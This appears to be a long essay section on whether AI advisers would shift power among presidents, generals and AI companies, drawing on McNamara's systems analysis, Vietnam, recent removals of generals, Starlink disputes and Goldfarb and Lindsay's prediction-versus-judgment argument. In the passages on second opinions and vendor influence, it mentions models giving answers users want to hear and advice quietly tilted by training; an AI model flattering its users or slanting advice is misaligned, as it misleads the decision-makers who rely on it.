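Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961, after a few weeks as president of Ford. He found that the Joint Chiefs recommended forces without giving their cost, while budget officials recommended totals without saying what forces the money would buy. Alain Enthoven, an economist who became head of McNamara's systems analysis office, said in an interview recorded as he was about to leave that the department used to produce a single "staff solution", which the secretary was supposed to accept or reject (Enthoven 1968, *Oral History Transcript*).

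McNamara hired young civilians from RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, and the press called them the "whiz kids". Their method, systems analysis, began with a clear statement of what a force was for. The analysts then listed ways to achieve that purpose and estimated what each would cost and how well it would work. Where they were unsure of a number, they ran the calculation three times, with a low, a likely and a high value. If all three gave the same answer, the number didn't matter much. If the answers differed, they told McNamara that he would have to use his judgment.

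The method soon let McNamara overrule the chiefs on nuclear weapons. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, recounts that in August 1961 the chiefs sent him a memorandum disagreeing among themselves about how many of every major weapon to buy. He asked them to try again, and they sent back the same disagreements. In September he circulated a paper in which his own analysts concluded that the extra $10 billion the services wanted would destroy very few additional targets. For the price of 45 more B-52 bombers, the country could buy 250 Minuteman missiles in protected silos, or six submarines carrying a total of 96 Polaris missiles. McNamara eventually capped the force at 1,000 Minutemen, 630 B-52s and 41 submarines, although the Air Force wanted many more missiles and a new bomber.

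*Civilian Control* quotes him as saying that it didn't bother him "in the slightest" to overrule even a unanimous recommendation, and that he wanted civilian experts so that he would not become "a captive of the Chiefs".

The analysts were most useful for finding unstated assumptions. When the Army proposed to defend American cities against Soviet missiles, it took its forecast of Soviet forces from the official intelligence estimates, which seemed a reliable source. But those estimates assumed that the United States would have no missile defence, so the Army was assuming that the Soviet Union would not respond to one. Enthoven credits McNamara himself with spotting the problem, helped by calculations his office had done. McNamara asked Enthoven and the secretary of the Army to go through the figures together. They found that the Soviet reaction was decisive and that most of what people had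 been arguing about hardly affected the result. The full defence of cities did not go ahead.

This is close to what the optimists hope an AI adviser would do, and a current language model could probably find an assumption like the Army's if given both documents. It is less certain that anyone would provide them. In 1961 Enthoven advised McNamara against demanding to see all of the services' studies, because he feared that officers would then press their analysts to slant them. McNamara demanded them anyway and told his staff to make sure the studies were not slanted. A president's AI adviser would need a similar rule, because it cannot find flaws in studies that generals withhold.

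McNamara did this without new laws. An act of 1958 had already given his office more authority, and one of his officials marvelled at how much one man could change "with no effort at all to alter the laws". The method itself shifted power, because for a while only his people could use it. The political scientist Robert Art, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* (2021), argued that by demanding this kind of analysis McNamara made the officers' usual grounds for a decision inadequate. Time magazine reported that the whiz kids often had more say in cold-war planning than the generals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness*, the services now had to submit cost studies of perhaps four or five alternatives, and frequently ended up with a system that was not their first choice.

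The services responded by learning the method. In 1965 the Air Force redirected Analytic Services (ANSER), a company that did research for it, away from long-range planning, and by the following year the company was doing more cost-effectiveness work, according to ANSER's *1966*. The Navy set up its own systems analysis division in 1966 under Elmo Zumwalt, who later became its top officer. By the end of 1968 Enthoven could say that the services, the Joint Chiefs and his own office all worked from the same pool of information with generally accepted methods. He counted this as a success, and it probably did improve the debate. But it also ended the advantage civilians had held for about five years, of having a method the officers lacked. With AI, that advantage could last a few weeks, because a general's staff can usually get the same commercial model.

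The analysts' influence also depended on McNamara. Enthoven thought that if the services had believed the new system was his own idea and not McNamara's, they would have got round it by going straight to McNamara. According to the official history, McNamara's influence peaked between 1963 and 1965. He never won the willing support of most senior officers. By the end of 1968 he had left and decisions were moving back towards the services, although much of his budgeting system survived.

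### What went wrong in Vietnam

The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022) retells a bitter joke about misleading numbers from the end of the Vietnam War, taken from a book by the strategist Harry Summers. In 1969 the new Nixon administration feeds all the data on the United States and North Vietnam into a Pentagon computer and asks when America will win. The computer answers, "You won in 1964!"

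The joke is a little unfair to Enthoven's office, which mostly worked on the forces the country would need years later. Enthoven said in 1968 that analysis played almost no part in military operations, and he wanted that to change. McNamara therefore had a strong independent staff for buying weapons but a much weaker one for questioning how the generals were fighting. In *Field Marshal McNamara*, the historian Bacevich distinguishes managing the Pentagon from managing wars.

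The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau produced independent analysis of the Vietnam War, and much of it was right. The bureau judged early on that the American effort had little chance of success. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Way a Drunk Uses a Lamp Post*, Reinstein (2018) found that Kennedy, Johnson and most of their top advisers used this analysis to confirm what they already believed. They usually ignored the reports they disliked. Sometimes they quoted the helpful sentences and left out the rest, and in 1967 some officials pressed analysts to reach a particular conclusion. Both presidents made major decisions in small informal meetings, so it was easy to exclude anyone who brought bad news.

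In October 1967, after years of reports that bombing was not pushing North Vietnam towards talks, Johnson told his advisers that he knew the bombing must be hurting the enemy. "I can feel it in my bones," he said, and nobody objected. Reinstein also blames the analysts, who had no spies in the government in Hanoi, wrote vaguely and often cited no sources. A language model would write more clearly and could cite its sources, but it would also have lacked information from spies in that government.

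Johnson had the kind of second opinion that AI is supposed to give leaders, and it did not improve his decisions much, though it may have done more for his power. A leader who picks the analysis he likes best depends less on his generals than one who has only their advice, even if he then makes a worse choice. AI would make picking easier, since an aide can put a question to a model ten different ways in a morning, and models tend to give the answers users want to hear.

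### Monitoring the generals' advice

An AI adviser could also strengthen civilians by checking the information generals send them, even if it gave no advice of its own. Feaver's inequality, g < p × c, shows how. In the earlier invented example, an officer gains 3 by padding an estimate and expects a penalty of 10 if civilians catch him.

Suppose that civilians who check estimates by hand catch one padded estimate in five:

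0.2 × 10 = 2

This is less than 3, so the officer pads the estimate. Now suppose that an AI system compares every estimate with past operations, supply tables and requests from other commands, and that civilians following up its warnings catch two in five:

0.4 × 10 = 4

This is more than 3, so he gives an honest figure. The threshold is 30 percent, because 3 divided by 10 is 0.3. The system can therefore miss most of the padding and still change what the officer does, but an improvement from 20 to 25 percent would not change it.

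The calculation assumes that honest officers are safe, which may not be true. An unusual estimate can be correct, and a system that looks for unusual estimates will flag some of those too. If f is the chance that civilians wrongly punish an honest officer, then honesty also has an expected cost, and the officer complies only when

g < (p − f) × c

With a detection rate of 40 percent and a wrongful punishment rate of 15 percent, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 10, or 2.5. The officer goes back to padding, because being honest no longer lowers his risk of punishment enough. Officers could also run their drafts through the same commercial model before submitting them and change whatever it flags. Civilians would then have to look for what the model misses, and would be in about the same position as before they had it.

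### What officers would still hold

Even with a very good AI adviser in the White House, officers would still write the detailed war plans, report what is ready to fight, and carry out the decision. Enthoven's people could find the flaw in the Army's case for missile defence because it was a flaw of logic that any careful reader could see on paper. A false count of working aircraft is harder to catch from Washington, because somebody has to go and look at the aircraft.

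Officers have a further advantage because only the armed forces can carry out a military plan. A president who prefers the AI's option to the chairman's still needs the generals to execute it, and they may show less goodwill after being bypassed. Civilians who design operations without officers can also make serious mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, complained that the problem was to keep the civilians from acting "piecemeal". He may have been protecting his own authority, but he may also have been right, and Kennedy would have needed other officers to tell him which.

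A leader who gets used to going round the generals may also stop hearing objections. Kennedy made Taylor chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1962. *Civilian Control* records that Taylor later said it was "amazing how few splits we had", because the other chiefs knew that he was close to McNamara and would never bring forward a paper McNamara wouldn't support. This apparent agreement meant that McNamara heard fewer objections to his own views. Enthoven, who had spent eight years helping to overrule the chiefs, worried more when they agreed with one another than when they argued. He thought that agreement usually meant a compromise, while arguments gave the secretary more options. China's leaders distrust their commanders, so they have a stronger reason than American leaders to go round them, but they have the same need for somebody to disagree with them.

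### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Civilian leaders can already get round a general by replacing him. Since early 2025 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have fired more than two dozen military leaders or pushed them into retirement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). Those removed include a chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the Army and the Navy, and the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

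Two of them held the post that matters most for strategic advice, the Joint Staff's director for strategy, plans and policy, known as the J5. The J5 normally produces and coordinates military plans for the chairman and the president (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon accuses newly fired general of leaking sensitive information to the media*, 2026). Lieutenant General Joseph McGee left the job in October 2025. CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner over what official says were leaks* describes his retirement as forced, and *Joint Chiefs’ top military planner latest general to be ousted from job* (Slayton and Nieberg, 2026) mentions reported disputes with Hegseth and Caine. Hegseth fired McGee's successor, Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, in October 2026, while Trump was considering new strikes on Iran.

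The Pentagon at first gave no reason for firing Sylvia. An unnamed official then accused him of leaking classified information about Iran and Ukraine to journalists and said he had failed three polygraph tests. CBS News could not verify the accusation, and two other Pentagon sources told CBS it was wrong, according to *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*. The article also cites a New York Times report that Sylvia denied sharing classified information and an Axios report that he had admitted it to investigators. In November the military was preparing charges, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed*, summarising the Washington Post.

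The official reasons for other removals, which CBS News covers in *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*, were brief or missing. Hegseth said the president should be able to pick his own adviser and that General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was "not the right man for the moment". He wanted military lawyers who were not "roadblocks". The Pentagon gave no reason for removing General Timothy Haugh, who ran the National Security Agency. Defence24's *Trump appoints new US Army Chief of Staff* notes that the Pentagon has also not explained the removal of General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, during the Iran war.

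Hegseth also wants fewer generals. In September 2026 he confirmed a 20 percent cut in generals and admirals, which the services must complete by 1 January 2027. Federal News Network's *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026) puts this at about 170 people, which would leave around 680. Hegseth called the cut "accountability, and long overdue", and had earlier argued that the Pentagon was top-heavy and that the money should go to fighting power. Pentagon figures in Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026) show that the number of active-duty generals and admirals rose from 831 in May 2025 to 851 in July 2026, although Hegseth spoke as if the cut had already happened.

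No public evidence links any of this to AI. It is not among the stated reasons, and nobody has reported that an AI system took over a removed officer's work. WHDH's *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* reports that Hegseth announced a new command for drones and robots in the same speech, but he did not present it as a replacement for the generals. One complaint from inside the Pentagon counts against a link. A source told CBS News that Dan Driscoll, the Army's civilian head until he resigned in 2026, was worried that Hegseth had pushed out many of the generals who were preparing the Army for new kinds of warfare.

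The removals therefore count somewhat against the view that AI would free civilians from the generals, because these civilians did not need AI. It could still make such removals less disruptive. A president might be more willing to dismiss a planning chief if software could draft the next plan, but so far this is a guess.

The removals also affect what officers will put in their advice. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse lost his job as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in August 2025, after news outlets reported his agency's early finding that American strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months. Whether he was removed because of the finding is not publicly known, but other officers may well assume that he was. Nancy Lacore, a vice admiral whom Hegseth fired without explanation, said in The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Brutally Taken Down by Navy Chief He Fired* that some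 of the remaining leaders may be giving him "only advice that he wants to hear". She is not neutral, since she has since won a seat in Congress as a Democrat and wants him removed. But if officers come to expect punishment for unwelcome findings, f in the inequality rises, and using a system to monitor their advice more closely will mostly lead them to agree with civilian leaders.

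## The view that power would pass to the companies

A president who relies on software instead of his planners still depends on the company that built it. The company's choices about training and updates affect the advice he gets. People who hold this view expect the company to become a third party alongside leaders and generals in military decisions, and to gain influence whichever of them uses the system better. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, wrote in a report on military AI that the spread of advanced systems through national militaries has given technology companies "a seat at the high table".

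### Epistemic delegation

Armies relied on contractors long before AI. *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Yilma Makonnen, a graduate student in security studies, explains why AI companies may be different. In Makonnen's terms, states engage in "epistemic delegation" when they "rely on private systems to produce, organize, and interpret the operational knowledge" behind military decisions.

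In ordinary contracting, a government hires a company to do things such as train an ally's soldiers, move equipment or guard a base, and it can check the work by looking at it. In epistemic delegation, the government hands over perception and interpretation to a company, whose software combines satellite images, drone video and reports from the ground, and officers make decisions from the result. Somebody soon complains if a haulage contractor takes ammunition to the wrong depot, but if the software leaves an enemy depot off the map, officers may never learn that they should have asked about it.

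Makonnen does not claim that companies replace commanders, and accepts that software with good logs could make some decisions easier to reconstruct. The article is mostly about battlefield systems, such as Palantir's in Ukraine. Extending its argument to strategic advice seems fair, since such advice is almost entirely interpretation, but a president usually has more time than a targeting officer and more people to ask.

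### How a vendor could influence advice

The most visible way a company can gain power is through its contracts. Its terms of use can forbid customers to use its model for certain purposes, as Anthropic's did before its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. An official who runs into such a limit at least knows that it exists, but the limit can still remove an option. If the terms rule out planning cyberattacks on power grids, for example, a president who wants that option needs another tool or human staff to plan it, and in a short crisis the plan may arrive too late.

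A company's influence through training is harder to see. A company can train a model to refuse some requests outright, but training also gives the model leanings, such as how heavily it weighs civilian deaths against speed or how soon it suggests negotiating. Annett, a researcher at the National Defense University, argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that legal and ethical limits work better when designers build them into a model's objectives, interface and escalation thresholds than when outside reviewers add them later. Annett means this as advice to the Pentagon on keeping control, but when the Pentagon buys a commercial model, the company has already done much of the designing.

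Even a small design choice, such as where to set an escalation threshold, can matter a lot. Suppose the designers have the system display a warning whenever it estimates the chance of enemy retaliation at 10 percent or more. The president would see a warning on a plan with an estimated risk of 11 percent but not on one with 9 percent. He might treat the two plans as quite different, although the estimates are too rough to separate them.

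Vendors also update their models, so a planner who asks the same question in March and in June may get different recommendations even if nothing else has changed. Michael Cody, an independent analyst, points out in *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the Pentagon relies heavily on models whose training data and update cycles it does not directly control. A company that hosts a model can also withdraw it. This would be a nuisance in peacetime, but in the first week of a war even the possibility of withdrawal might make officials more careful about offending the company.

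The companies' engineers may also gain influence, because somebody has to connect the system to the government's data and explain its odd answers. If only the vendor's staff can do this, a general who doubts a recommendation will have to ask them, and their explanation becomes part of the advice. In Feaver's terms, the general is now the car owner and the company is the mechanic. More senior people from the companies may have influence too. A commentary in Army Technology, a trade publication, objects to giving technology executives military advisory roles, because they would learn early what the forces need and could steer purchases towards their own firms. It adds that no formal mechanism exists to vet or limit their influence.

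All of these channels matter more once the military depends on the system. Cody expects dependence to come from habit, as staff adopt a drafting aid for convenience and a temporary permission becomes standard practice. Makonnen adds that governments can easily audit or replace a system at the edge of their work, but hesitate to limit one that operations rely on. This gives the vendor leverage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vendor's conditions cost the department 10 a year, and that moving to a competitor would cost 25 in retraining, security approvals and lost time. If the department plans two years ahead, staying costs 20 and leaving costs 25, so it accepts the conditions. If it could move for 15, it would leave. A vendor can therefore impose conditions that cost its customer nearly as much as switching would, and the cost of switching tends to grow with use.

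The last channel is the framing of options. According to INSS, AI systems increasingly determine which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach commanders. Suppose a president asks how to reopen a blocked strait and the system returns three plans, all naval. Without refusing any request, it has left out an offer to insure merchant ships and a quiet deal through a neutral country. When a general leaves out an option, another general may mention it, but if the general's staff and the White House use the same model, both lists may omit the same option.

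A company may influence a president's decisions about war without intending to, because many of a model's leanings come from its training data or from design habits that nobody thought about. If those leanings affect the advice, the president loses some control over the decision, but it is not obvious that anyone else gains it. It is a little odd to call the company's influence power when the company didn't get anything it wanted.

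### What outsourcing did to control over force

In *The Market for Force* (2005), the political scientist Deborah Avant examined an earlier form of outsourcing, between private security companies and their customers. Some people expected these companies to strengthen states, and others expected them to weaken states' hold on violence. In the chapter *Private security and the control of force*, Avant notes that the two camps also meant different things by control. Functional control is about whether force effectively defends the state's interests, political control is about who decides about force, and social control is about whether its use fits the values of the society and the law.

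A government can gain one kind of control while losing another. If it hires a company to train an ally's army, that army may improve sooner, but legislators who monitor troop deployments will have less to monitor. Avant therefore describes outsourcing as redistributing control over force rather than simply taking it from the state. The company and the people who sign and manage the contract often gain control, while those who used to supervise the work in other ways lose it.

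An AI adviser could have a similar effect. Its plans might be better than the staff's, which would improve functional control. But political control would move from the officers who used to write the plans to the vendor and the officials who manage its contract. Most of those officials work for the defense secretary, so some of the control the generals lost would go to civilian officials. The comparison is weaker on supervision, because private security companies mostly carry out tasks that a client can watch.

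### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

The best evidence that a company's decision can affect a military operation comes from Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's forces have used it since the first days of Russia's 2022 invasion to talk to one another, fly drones and aim artillery.

According to Snopes (2023), Ukraine asked Musk in 2022 to enable Starlink coverage near the coast of Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused. The Ukrainians had thought coverage was already on, but it never had been. The best-known account, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that newspapers published in September 2023, was partly wrong. It said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn coverage off, and that the drones had then lost their connection on their way to the fleet and washed ashore. Musk denied it, and Isaacson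 corrected himself the next day. Isaacson later explained that he had mistaken an existing policy for a decision made that night, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

Musk said he refused because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war, and because American sanctions prevented it from serving Crimea without government approval. Snopes asked the Treasury to confirm the point about sanctions but had received no reply when it published. Musk also said he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to switch the service on, but that none came. Even in the corrected account, a company decided whether an allied military could carry out an attack.

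In 2025 Reuters reported a separate incident from the same month, in which Musk did have coverage switched off (republished in Insurance Journal, 2025). Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut service in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was then trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to hit targets, and a Ukrainian officer said the outage was why troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error, and Musk had said a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing.

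The three people thought Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. Some senior American officials had the same fear, and Musk had been talking privately with the administration for weeks, so he may have been acting on a concern the government shared. But when Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during the outage, they got few explanations.

### The speed limit of 2026

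In 2023 the Pentagon took over payment for much of Ukraine's Starlink service under a contract. The government also bought Starshield, a military version meant partly to prevent a repeat of 2022. On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection when moving faster than about 100 miles an hour. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports that this kept Ukraine from using drones to intercept Russian attack drones and to supply soldiers at the front. Full speed returned on 24 October, but the limit was back by 12 November. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), by late November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where it hurt Ukraine's attacks on Russian supply lines.

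Nobody has publicly established who ordered the limit. Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decide such things. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision was SpaceX's, and Hegseth suggested that the company's terms of service allowed it. Sources told CBS News that Musk had made the decision, according to its report *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. Officials told Reuters that the order came from the White House, though one of them said Trump had not personally demanded it, according to UNN's *The order to restrict Starlink for Ukraine* (2026). Musk also wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using the system for offensive drone strikes and that the "loophole was closed", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk claims Kyiv violated Starshield terms by using in war*. Ukrainian officials dispute that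 they broke the terms, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

Congress has had trouble finding out who restricted Starlink's operation in Ukraine. UNN's *The Pentagon refused to investigate restrictions on Starlink's operation in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general turned down nine senators who asked for an investigation, saying that the matter belonged to the Air Force. Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) then wrote to Musk, telling him to preserve his records and asking who had authorised the restrictions. Ukrainian drone crews noticed the limit the night it took effect, but weeks later senators could not say whether the government or the company had imposed it. A slight bias in an AI system's advice would be far harder to notice, let alone trace.

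The closest example of a company acting as a third voice is from the summer of 2026, when Zelensky wanted to use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia and Musk did not allow it. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that Zelensky asked Trump in July to help win Musk's permission, and that Trump did not commit himself. Zelensky later said that he had believed Musk had already agreed when he persuaded Trump, and then found out that Musk had not. Trump complained that he had been tricked, according to Zelensky's account in *Musk 'may change his mind' on using Starlink over Russian territory* (Kyiv Independent, 2026). The Financial Times reported that Musk was open to the idea and thought the White House should decide, but *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) cites three sources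 who said he was still against it.

Starlink provides connections, not advice, so it is evidence mainly about the power a company gains from terms of use, the ability to withdraw service, and customers' dependence. A single AI company would probably have less of this power than SpaceX. By mid-2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while OneWeb, its most advanced competitor in low orbit, had about 650, so Ukraine had no real substitute for Starlink, whereas the Pentagon can choose among several AI vendors.

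### Three replies

Some people doubt that AI companies would gain much power, since arms makers have never chosen targets. This argument works best against the worry that companies would gain power through their terms of use, because officials who think of AI as equipment will expect to use it for anything the law allows. A retired general writing in Fortune (2026) thinks that elected officials and military leaders should settle how armies use AI, rather than companies' usage policies. But unlike a bomber, AI can rank targets, as Claude did through Maven in the Iran war, and draft the president's options. The comparison with arms makers therefore does little to answer worries about how companies train AI and how it frames those options.

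Competition is a better answer to several of the other worries. The American Bazaar recounts that when Anthropic would not drop its restrictions, OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon. A vendor that knows its customer can leave has less to gain from strict terms or a threat to withdraw. But competition helps only if the customer keeps alternatives ready, which costs money. Radoslaw Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, told Reuters that in peacetime you want the best product at the best price, but "in wartime, you want redundancy".

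Competition between model makers does less to limit the power of the company whose platform runs the models. Replacing Claude inside Maven is probably much easier than replacing Maven, which holds the data connections and the screens that officers have learned to use, so Palantir's position may be more secure than that of any company whose models it carries. Competition also does little to limit the influence of a model's framing, unless officials put the same question to several models and the models frame it differently. It may even encourage vendors to train models that please whoever renews the contract, which would shift influence to the buyer.

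Unlike an ordinary customer, the state can also compel a company, exclude it or build its own system. Musk's remark about a presidential order suggests that compulsion can work even when a company openly refuses. Congress can also withhold money. Representative Jim Himes, who is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January, told Musk in a letter that the Starshield disruptions called into question every contract the government has with SpaceX (Himes 2026). *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman 2026) describes one method, ring fencing, in which lawmakers block money for a project until the company meets their conditions. Lawmakers had not used it by late November, and Himes may lack the votes.

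The government's own needs limit such threats. When Trump and Musk quarrelled in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat, but Reuters found that NASA's lawyers had felt they had to consider whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending the contract. The government can exclude an AI company more easily when competitors can replace it, so its power to do so depends partly on how much competition officials have preserved.

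Building its own system would give the state the most control. The general in Fortune wants Washington to invest in open-source models that it can inspect and run without outside limits. An opinion piece for Fox News calls for government ownership of the core defence algorithms and a long-term supply of AI engineers with security clearances. A government that ran its own copy of a model would not have to accept a company's terms, updates or withdrawal, and with its own engineers it could stop relying on the vendor to explain the model's answers. The Belfer Center notes that most smaller countries cannot afford to do this. A government that started from someone else's model would also inherit that model's leanings. If it trained one from scratch, its own engineers would choose the leanings, and the office that employed them would gain influence.

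Quiet influence through training and framing is therefore the hardest kind to prevent, and Feaver's inequality helps explain why. Suppose a vendor gains 2 by getting its way and loses 20 if the government punishes it, and that the government punishes whatever it detects. An open refusal is certain to be noticed, so the expected penalty is 20, far more than the gain. If the vendor instead tilts the model's advice and the chance of detection is one in twenty, the expected penalty is 1, which is less than the gain. An accidental tilt is worse in one respect, because the threat of punishment can't deter a company that doesn't know about the tilt.

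Testing could raise the chance of detection. Suppose that a neutral adviser would recommend force in half of a set of invented crises, and a tilted one in 60 percent. If testers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of catching the tilt, the standard formula gives the number of independent runs they need:

(1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.10² ≈ 194

Testers could run an AI adviser through 194 simulated crises in an afternoon, more than any president will face. They would still need a baseline for comparison, such as a neutral adviser recommending force half the time, and presidents and generals have never agreed on one.

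## The view that officers' judgment would stay indispensable

Somebody would have to decide how many lives reopening a strait is worth to set such a baseline, and no test of an AI system can answer that. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay call this kind of decision judgment. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argued that AI will make people more important in war. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction must be combined with. Both are scarce in war. People who expect officers to keep their influence often start from this argument.

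### Prediction and judgment

An earlier essay by the same two writers, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an enemy's next move. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. As predictions become easier to make, there is more work for people who can say which predictions matter and what to do about them, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

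Lindsay uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but the decision also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying the umbrella.

A president who wants to reopen a strait has the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI adviser gives a naval convoy an 80 percent chance of reopening it and a 20 percent chance of starting a wider war instead. The president values an open strait at 50 and puts the cost of a wider war at W. He should send the convoy if

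0.8 × 50 > 0.2 × W

that is, if W is below 200. A president who puts the cost at 150 sends the convoy, and one who puts it at 300 does not. If a better model lowers the estimated risk of war to 15 percent, the threshold rises to about 283, and the two presidents still disagree. At 5 percent the threshold is 950 and both would send it. A good enough forecast can therefore settle some arguments, but the decisions that reach a president are seldom so easy.

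This does not yet show that generals' judgment would stay indispensable, because the president sets W, and Feaver's "right to be wrong" protects that authority. Much of what a general tells a president, such as how many troops a plan needs or how many ships it would lose, is prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and they expect prediction to get cheaper. They argue that people will stay indispensable but don't specify which people.

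The officers' claim is stronger when the president's aims are vague, as they usually are. He may ask for an open strait, no wider war and few casualties, and someone has to turn that into orders about which ships go first and when they may fire. McChrystal's planners made such choices when they picked a population figure for Afghanistan and rated a risk as medium. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI helps little in setting objectives and limits on force, helps somewhat in planning operations, and cannot replace leaders in motivating troops.

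They also expect the difficulty of judgment to affect who decides. If a commander can say in advance exactly what to do in each situation, he can decide once and let machines apply the decision everywhere, which concentrates power at the top. If situations vary too much for that, junior people have to make more of the decisions themselves. Goldfarb and Lindsay think war is mostly of the second kind. They sort military work like this:

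| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

An AI strategic adviser would work in the bottom row, and often in the right-hand corner of it.

### Why war is a bad place for AI

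In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) explained why good data and clear aims are so scarce in war. Commercial AI works because companies operate within stable institutions, with shared technical standards, enforceable agreements and customers whose behaviour is fairly regular. A ride-sharing company can automate routes and billing because it has standard maps and plenty of records of earlier trips. Wars tend to break out where institutions are weak, and the people fighting them lie, hide and change their methods.

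Lindsay examined eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning, and found problems with all of them in war. Governments dispute their goals and change them during the fighting. Each war has features that no earlier war had. What a system must learn also changes quickly, and would change even faster if AI sped up the fighting. Tolerance for error is the easiest condition to meet, because armies accept many mistakes, though not in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation.

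When aims are unclear, officials may measure whatever they can count. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, gives the example of McNamara's "body count" in Vietnam. An AI adviser told to maximize that count would have found better ways to raise it.

Lindsay expects AI to do best in military work that most resembles peacetime office work, such as logistics, personnel and medicine. This is consistent with how Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil, which is mainly for reports and summaries. Central Command's use of Claude to rank targets in Iran fits Lindsay's view less well, although Lindsay allowed that AI could work in combat where the task is well defined.

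His historical example is David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas thought nobody could make the software reliable, because the battle could not be rehearsed and the enemy might change his weapons on the day. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, but a nuclear war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave them no time. Likewise, a staff could notice an AI adviser's mistakes and correct for them in a long war, but would not have time to do so in a short nuclear crisis.

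### What better models change

Some of Lindsay's 2023 article already looks out of date. He wrote that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away and that artificial general intelligence was "still just science fiction". By January 2026 American planners were using Anthropic's tools to prepare a raid into Venezuela, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. One of the eight conditions was that a task should not need long chains of reasoning based on wide background knowledge, but language models now do this routinely. Another was a large stock of worked examples, but a general-purpose model can attempt a problem without any.

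Models can also predict judgment. Given a president's speeches and past decisions, a model could probably estimate his W quite well, which is roughly what Rozenshtein's imagined TrumpGPT would do for civil servants. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) leaves the general question more open than the 2022 article did. It assumes that tools for thinking replace the skill of carrying out a task, and that they "may or may not be complements to judgment, depending on their type". The paper is about such tools in general, not about war.

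Other parts of the argument hold however good the models get. A model can't reliably work out a plan that an enemy leader has told nobody, however well it reasons. An enemy who faces a capable AI also has a reason to feed it false data, or to change the problem so that its answer no longer applies. Even a perfect estimate of W would not give a model the right to choose, because the president's right comes from the voters.

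None of this favours officers much, though, because the enemy's secrets are hidden from generals too, and civilians hold the authority that voters grant. Whatever the models can do, officers keep their authority over soldiers and their responsibility for what those soldiers do. These are good reasons to include officers in the discussions, but weaker reasons to believe an officer's forecast over a machine's.

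Practitioners report something in between. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan, writing in War on the Rocks in February 2026 about sustained use of language models in real planning, found that AI "raised the floor" by making it much quicker to draft and revise a coherent plan. But in the planner's account, plans mostly fail because nobody has decided which aim comes first when they cannot all be met, and AI did not resolve that. A model could rank the aims if asked, but its ranking would not bind the Navy, the Air Force or the Japanese government, all of which might accept a ranking from a commander or a president.

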